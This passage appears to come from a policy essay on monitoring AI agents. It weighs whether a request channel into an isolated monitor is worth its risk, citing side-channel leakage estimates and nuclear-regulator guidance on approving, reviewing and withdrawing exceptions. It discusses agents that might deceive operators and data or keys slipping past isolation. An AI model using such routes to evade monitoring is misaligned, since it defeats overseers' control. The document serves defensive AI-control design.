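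The comparison is imperfect because AI agents, unlike nuclear safety equipment, might try to deceive their operators or learn from the messages they receive. The guidance also sets conditions rather than recording failures, so it shows how experienced regulators limit a two-way link but doesn't help estimate *r*.

### Two proposals for AI

The data diodes suggested in *Frontier AI Auditing* would confirm that a data centre is still running the model that auditors examined. This check is the same every day, so a request channel would add very little to *d*₀. The proposal combines continuous automated monitoring with periodic in-depth assessments and extra reviews after a serious incident or a new release. Auditors could get access to a model's internals, governance records and staff on those occasions. The return path therefore consists mainly of people, who arrive at agreed times and can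 ask new questions.

Even a site with no request channel may let some information in. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) considers how inspectors could stop a data centre's owner from smuggling data past monitored cables, for example by radio or through power lines. It proposes limiting this leakage to a few kilobits a second instead of trying to eliminate it. At 5 kilobits a second, moving a 70-billion-parameter model in or out would take more than three years.

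Accepting that limit makes the defences much cheaper. MIRI estimates that enclosures, filters, jammers and sensors for a group of eight server racks would cost $35,000 to $150,000, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the cost of the racks. Guards and inspections would be extra, and taking apart ten racks could destroy hardware worth tens of millions of dollars. The figures come from three weeks of research and a design that nobody has built. MIRI recommends building a prototype and attacking it before anyone relies on the design.

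An operator who tolerates leakage of five kilobits a second, about 900,000 times the capacity of the hourly menu, may still have reason to refuse the menu's 20 bits. A side channel is useful to an attacker only if a hidden receiver is on the watched system's side, where inspectors may find it, while the request channel comes with a working receiver that acts on what it receives. The two limits also guard against different things. MIRI's cap makes it slow to move a whole model, but at 5 kilobits a second a 256-bit key would cross in a twentieth of a second.

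The side-channel estimate affects the decision rule because strict isolation doesn't reduce the risk of inbound commands to zero, so *r* should include only the risk that the request channel adds. If side channels and careless visitors already create a 0.3% yearly chance of a comparable compromise, and a request channel would raise the total to 0.8%, then *r* is 0.5%.

### Granting, reviewing and withdrawing an exception

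Before granting an exception, the operator should install the best one-way substitutes and measure *d*₀ with them running. The application should then list each request, the incidents it would help to detect, and the estimates of *r* and *C* with reasons. The estimate of *C* should include harm to outsiders. Someone who doesn't answer to the monitor's managers or to the agents' operators should approve the application.

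The NRC's draft guide *Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026) offers a model for handling later changes to a request channel. Under the guide, a licensee whose plant needs remote access should specify the conditions that allow it and ensure that it doesn't create a route for any stage of an attack scenario. Before changing a critical system, the licensee should show that the change introduces no unaddressed weakness and keeps existing protections in place. The licensee needs the NRC's prior approval only for changes that would make the security plan less effective. Applied to a request channel, this model would require outside approval for adding a request or shortening the interval between slots, but the operator could remove a request at any time.

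The draft guide also calls for reviews by people independent of those who run the security programme, as often as the risk requires, with findings recorded in writing. Reviewers of a request channel should check the logs for how often a request changed a verdict. In the first year, there would be too few real incidents to judge the channel by. Even if it turned one incident in ten from a miss into a detection, there would be a 35% chance of no such case among ten incidents. After three years and 30 incidents, that chance would fall to 4%, and an operator who still had no examples should close the channel. Planting incidents could give reviewers an answer sooner.

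An exception should also have an expiry date, so that it ends unless someone decides to renew it. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly recommends that audit findings state the assumptions they depend on and lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. A channel's approval could lapse when the developer replaces the agents' model or the monitor's, since either change could make the estimates of *r* and the detection rates wrong. It should also lapse when a faster link or a replica makes the requests unnecessary.

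Closing the request channel has to be practical. Staff should keep the one-way substitutes running while the channel is open, because otherwise closing it would leave the monitor worse off than before it had one, and nobody would want to do it. Anyone on duty should be able to break the inward link with the key switch, but only the independent approver should be able to restore it. It would be reasonable to close the channel if the logs don't match, if nobody can explain a request, or if agents change their behaviour soon after one. In the worked case, closing the channel for a week means a loss of about 0.02 units from missed incidents, compared with 100 from a compromise. If closing it would prevent the larger loss, it is worth doing whenever the chance of a compromise that week is more than about one in 5,000.
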